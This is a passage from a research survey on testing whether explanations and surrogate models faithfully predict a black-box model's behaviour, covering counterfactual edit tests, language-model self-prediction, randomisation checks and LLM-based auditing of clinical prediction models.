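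*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Under this definition, the second premise is hardly needed, but "faithful" no longer implies anything about the model's internal process. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead states that its explanations are claims about behaviour, not about internal computation.

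The reply is convincing for people who use N as it is, on inputs like those in the test, but it doesn't help someone who plans to retrain N or remove part of it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, which makes "the same predictions" hard to establish from single runs. Classifiers like those in CEBaB return probabilities, so one run is enough. For generated text, an evaluator has to estimate how often a behaviour occurs before and after the edit.

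### Whether language models can predict themselves

If predicting the effects of edits required knowledge of the mechanism, a language model might have an advantage in predicting itself. Early results on self-prediction were poor. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to edit an input so that their own answer would change to a given target, then gave each model its edited input. On school mathematics problems, most models reached the target in fewer than 10 percent of cases. One model had to revise a problem so that it would answer 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

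This task requires a model to predict its own behaviour and write a suitable problem, so failure could come from either. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models don't spontaneously predict their own behaviour when they write such edits. Telling them to didn't significantly improve the results.

Mayne and colleagues instead measured whether a model's explanation helps someone else. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

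(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. The measured scores were between 11 and 37 percent over 7,000 pairs of questions, so the explanations were informative but left most of the errors in place. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

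Karvonen and colleagues asked models directly whether a stated edit would change their behaviour. In one test, a user describes a conflict, adds an opinion about who was at fault and asks for a verdict. The model must then predict whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predicted a change every time. The researchers then trained it on about 37,000 examples of how other edits had affected its behaviour. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 percent of those where it hadn't. A much larger Qwen model never predicted a change before training. After training, it predicted one in only 11 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in none of those where it hadn't.

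To test whether a trained model uses information about its own internal state to predict its behaviour, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true with the roles reversed. A predictor can therefore learn the effects of edits from examples of behaviour alone, which makes accurate prediction weaker evidence that it captures the black box's mechanism.

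Mayne and colleagues did find that self-explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The results may be compatible, because Karvonen and colleagues gave the outside model thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. A model's apparent self-knowledge may be familiarity with its own habits, which another model can acquire from enough examples.

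Information from inside a model doesn't always improve predictions of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and asked it to judge whether particular edits would change the behaviour of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Claude gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81.4 percent of the time without tools, and between 80.8 and 81.2 percent of the time with each tool. In the 479 cases where the edited feature was a cause, one tool's text descriptions explicitly named it as the cause only 3 times. This may be a limit of current tools, since the researchers didn't test methods that examine a model's weights or circuits.

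### Edits that the test leaves out

One way an unlisted concept can mislead is by biasing the surrogate. Gao and Chen describe how a surrogate without the food labels attributes some of food's effect on N to service. Hiding two of CEBaB's four concepts instead of one raised the S-Learner's L2 distance from 1.10 to 1.29 for BERT and from 1.15 to 1.30 for RoBERTa. A test with edited reviews detects this bias because it raises the error.

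The other way is harder to detect. Suppose N gives lower ratings to reviews that mention high prices, and price is missing from both the explainer and the test. The edits to food and service don't change the remarks about price. Unless price changes how N responds to those edits, its influence cancels in N(x') − N(x), and an explainer can have zero error without any information about price. This is more serious for a model like Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail classifier, which used race and gender. An auditor who edited only the other features could get a very low error and learn nothing about how the classifier used race or gender.

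A partial check is to compare N's outputs on many real texts that have the same values for every listed concept. If the outputs vary widely, N is responding to something that isn't on the list, though the check doesn't show what that is.

Single-concept edits can also miss interactions, an objection that Mayne and colleagues raise against most earlier tests. An example from Karvonen and colleagues shows how large an interaction can be. Gemma 3 27B often misdescribed the output range of a short computer function whose two parameters had the names "max" and "min". The researchers renamed the parameters and counted the errors:

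| Parameter names | Wrong descriptions |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Replacing one neutral name with "max" or "min" raises the error rate only slightly, but using both names causes the error most of the time. When both are present, replacing "max" lowers the error rate by 70 points and replacing "min" lowers it by 80. A surrogate that added these effects would predict that replacing both lowers the rate by an impossible 150 points, when the actual fall was 84.

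The objection applies less to the ICaCE-Error than it may seem, because any double edit consists of two single edits in a row:

N(both changed) − N(x) = [N(first changed) − N(x)] + [N(both changed) − N(first changed)].

The second bracket is also a single-concept edit, but it starts from a text in which the other concept has already changed. A test with enough such starting texts covers interactions. If these texts are rare, errors on them barely affect the average, so an evaluator should check which combinations of values the originals contain.

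An average can also hide differences between small and large changes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to separate two classes of points in a plane and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided. He fitted a separate logistic regression to the network's outputs on random points near each one, then tested it on new ones. He also computed a skill score, defined as one minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the error of always predicting the network's average output.

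| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| all | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate was worst close to the point it was meant to explain. At the point itself, its probability was off by 0.19 on average. The overall error is much lower because it weights each region by its share of the test points, and most of them lie far away. Points on a decision boundary are a hard case because the network's output changes quickly there, but people often want explanations for these close decisions. In CEBaB, many editors replaced most of a review, so a low average error may likewise be weak evidence that a surrogate can predict the effect of changing one word.

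A test can also include edited records that could never exist. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73 percent of the results were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Good predictions on such records are of little use to someone asking about real people.

### What a person can read from the explainer

A causal proxy model returns numbers without reasons, as does a procedure that rewrites a review and runs N on the result, but the numbers can still be useful. A CEBaB review has four concepts with two alternative values each, so eight predictions cover every change to a single concept. Someone who wants to know which of these changes would have earned a fifth star can look it up in a short table. But the table applies only to that review and doesn't give a general rule about N.

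A readable surrogate does provide such a rule. Gao and Chen plot the weights of their linear model for BERT, measured relative to a one-star rating. The weights for positive remarks about service and noise are largest for four stars, while the weight for positive remarks about ambiance is largest for five. A causal proxy model has no such weights, but it predicts BERT's responses much better than the readable S-Learner.

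A low error doesn't necessarily show that the weights people see are accurate, either. Gao and Chen's model also predicts from pseudo-concepts, which have no names and don't appear in the plot, so it could predict well partly because of them.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, by Kumar and Ahuja, shows that this can go badly wrong. It examines explanations made up of concepts found inside an image classifier, each with an importance score. Earlier researchers measured faithfulness by having a surrogate reconstruct the classifier's output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja took a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the classifier's own last layer, and replaced the importance scores with random values, then replaced the concepts as well.

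One earlier measure still gave a perfect result with random importance scores, because its surrogate never used them. Another used a surrogate with a million trained parameters. In one version, this surrogate reproduced the classifier's top class for 9 percent of images with the perfect explanation and 98 percent with a completely random one, so the high agreement came from the surrogate rather than the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure adds up the concepts, weighted by their importance scores. Its average error in total variation rose from 0 to 0.86 with random scores and to 0.88 with a completely random explanation.

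They then tested seven published methods on object recognition. The best had an average error of 0.195. Another method matched the classifier's top class for 98.9 percent of images but had an error of 0.63. These tests measured factual agreement, since nobody edited the images. The randomisation check would work equally well with the ICaCE-Error. An evaluator can scramble the weights shown to users and compute the error again. If the error barely changes, those weights weren't responsible for the good predictions.

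Readable weights can also be unstable. In another experiment, Burger fitted linear surrogates to a model of census data and varied how he sampled the points for fitting. Shuffling feature values between those points hardly affected the error on nearby real records, which stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but it changed the most important feature in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Drawing a new sample alone changed it in 8 percent. A test with single-feature edits is stricter here because a feature's weight in a linear surrogate is the predicted effect of changing that feature by one unit, so surrogates with different weights make different predictions.

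### Whether faithful surrogates exposed planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model can find known faults in prediction models. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It had access only to their predictions and had to return a surrogate and a separate list of problems.

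The surrogates were very accurate, with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. The auditor listed the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and put it first in 68 of those. But these results don't show that the surrogates exposed the flaws, because the problem lists came from the same queries as the surrogates, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to find a flaw by reading a surrogate. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws without a surrogate, although its programmers knew which kinds to look for.

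The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, so they would have been difficult to read. An analyst's simpler surrogate had 42 terms and a mean R² of 0.959. Liu and Yang write that the longer surrogates can be tested, but that a clinician couldn't understand one at a glance.

A surrogate can also have a high R² and miss a flaw in the black box entirely. Suppose the black box's predictions have a variance of 2 on the log-odds scale that Liu and Yang used, and a flaw lowers them by 1 for a tenth of patients. A surrogate that matches the black box except for this flaw has a mean squared error of about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 once its intercept has adjusted, which gives an R² of 0.955. The ICaCE-Error can also be low despite the missed flaw if few test edits move a patient into or out of the affected group.

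The auditor's problem lists also needed checking. Of the 1,089 problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those described something real but too small to pass. They couldn't find 15 percent of the 1,089 in the models, although some of these may hold only for a particular profile of patient.

### Accurate about the model, wrong about the world

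A surrogate can imitate a black box closely and still miss what makes it good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025, *Faithful to What?*) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92. The network predicted the real costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the surrogate and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

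The network's advantage over the direct linear model was 0.09, about as large as the part of the network's output that the surrogate failed to reproduce. A surrogate can therefore have a high R² and still miss the improvement that justified using a network. That doesn't explain why the surrogate scored 0.67 and the direct model 0.78, because both are linear. If the surrogate's errors in predicting the network had been unrelated to the network's own errors, the surrogate would have scored about 0.80. The two sets of errors must have tended to go in the same direction, and one dataset doesn't show how common that is.

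Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using data from middle-income areas. A linear surrogate matched the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas, with an R² of around 0.65. The surrogate predicted actual prices less accurately than the network in middle-income areas, but more accurately in high-income areas, which were outside the network's training range. How well the surrogate matched the network therefore didn't show which of them predicted prices more accurately.

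Liu and Yang found a similar gap for the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra listed in the eight models without planted flaws. Only 11 percent of the 601 relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of random pairs of features. A flexible model learns some noise, so a faithful description of the model can include relationships that don't hold in new patients.

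A low error is therefore no reason to trust N, but this doesn't count against a surrogate meant to explain N.

### Claims that a low error supports

A low error reflects good substitute texts if the explainer queries N, and a good approximation of N if the explainer is a surrogate. Other claims need further evidence, assuming that the error is well below those of the uninformed baselines:

| Claim | Supported by a low error? | Further evidence needed |
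|---|---|---|
| The explainer will predict N's response to similar edits of similar texts | yes, on average | errors for each concept and size of edit |
| N hardly responds to service | yes, if the explainer predicts this and its error on service edits is low | N's outputs on a few service edits |
| N does not use race | only if the test edited race | edits to race and to features that reveal it |
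| The explainer can handle two changes at once | only if the originals covered the combinations | double edits |
| The weights shown to users produce the good predictions | no | the error after scrambling those weights |
| N works internally as the surrogate does | no | changes to N's internal values |
| N is accurate, or its patterns hold in the world | no | data on real outcomes |
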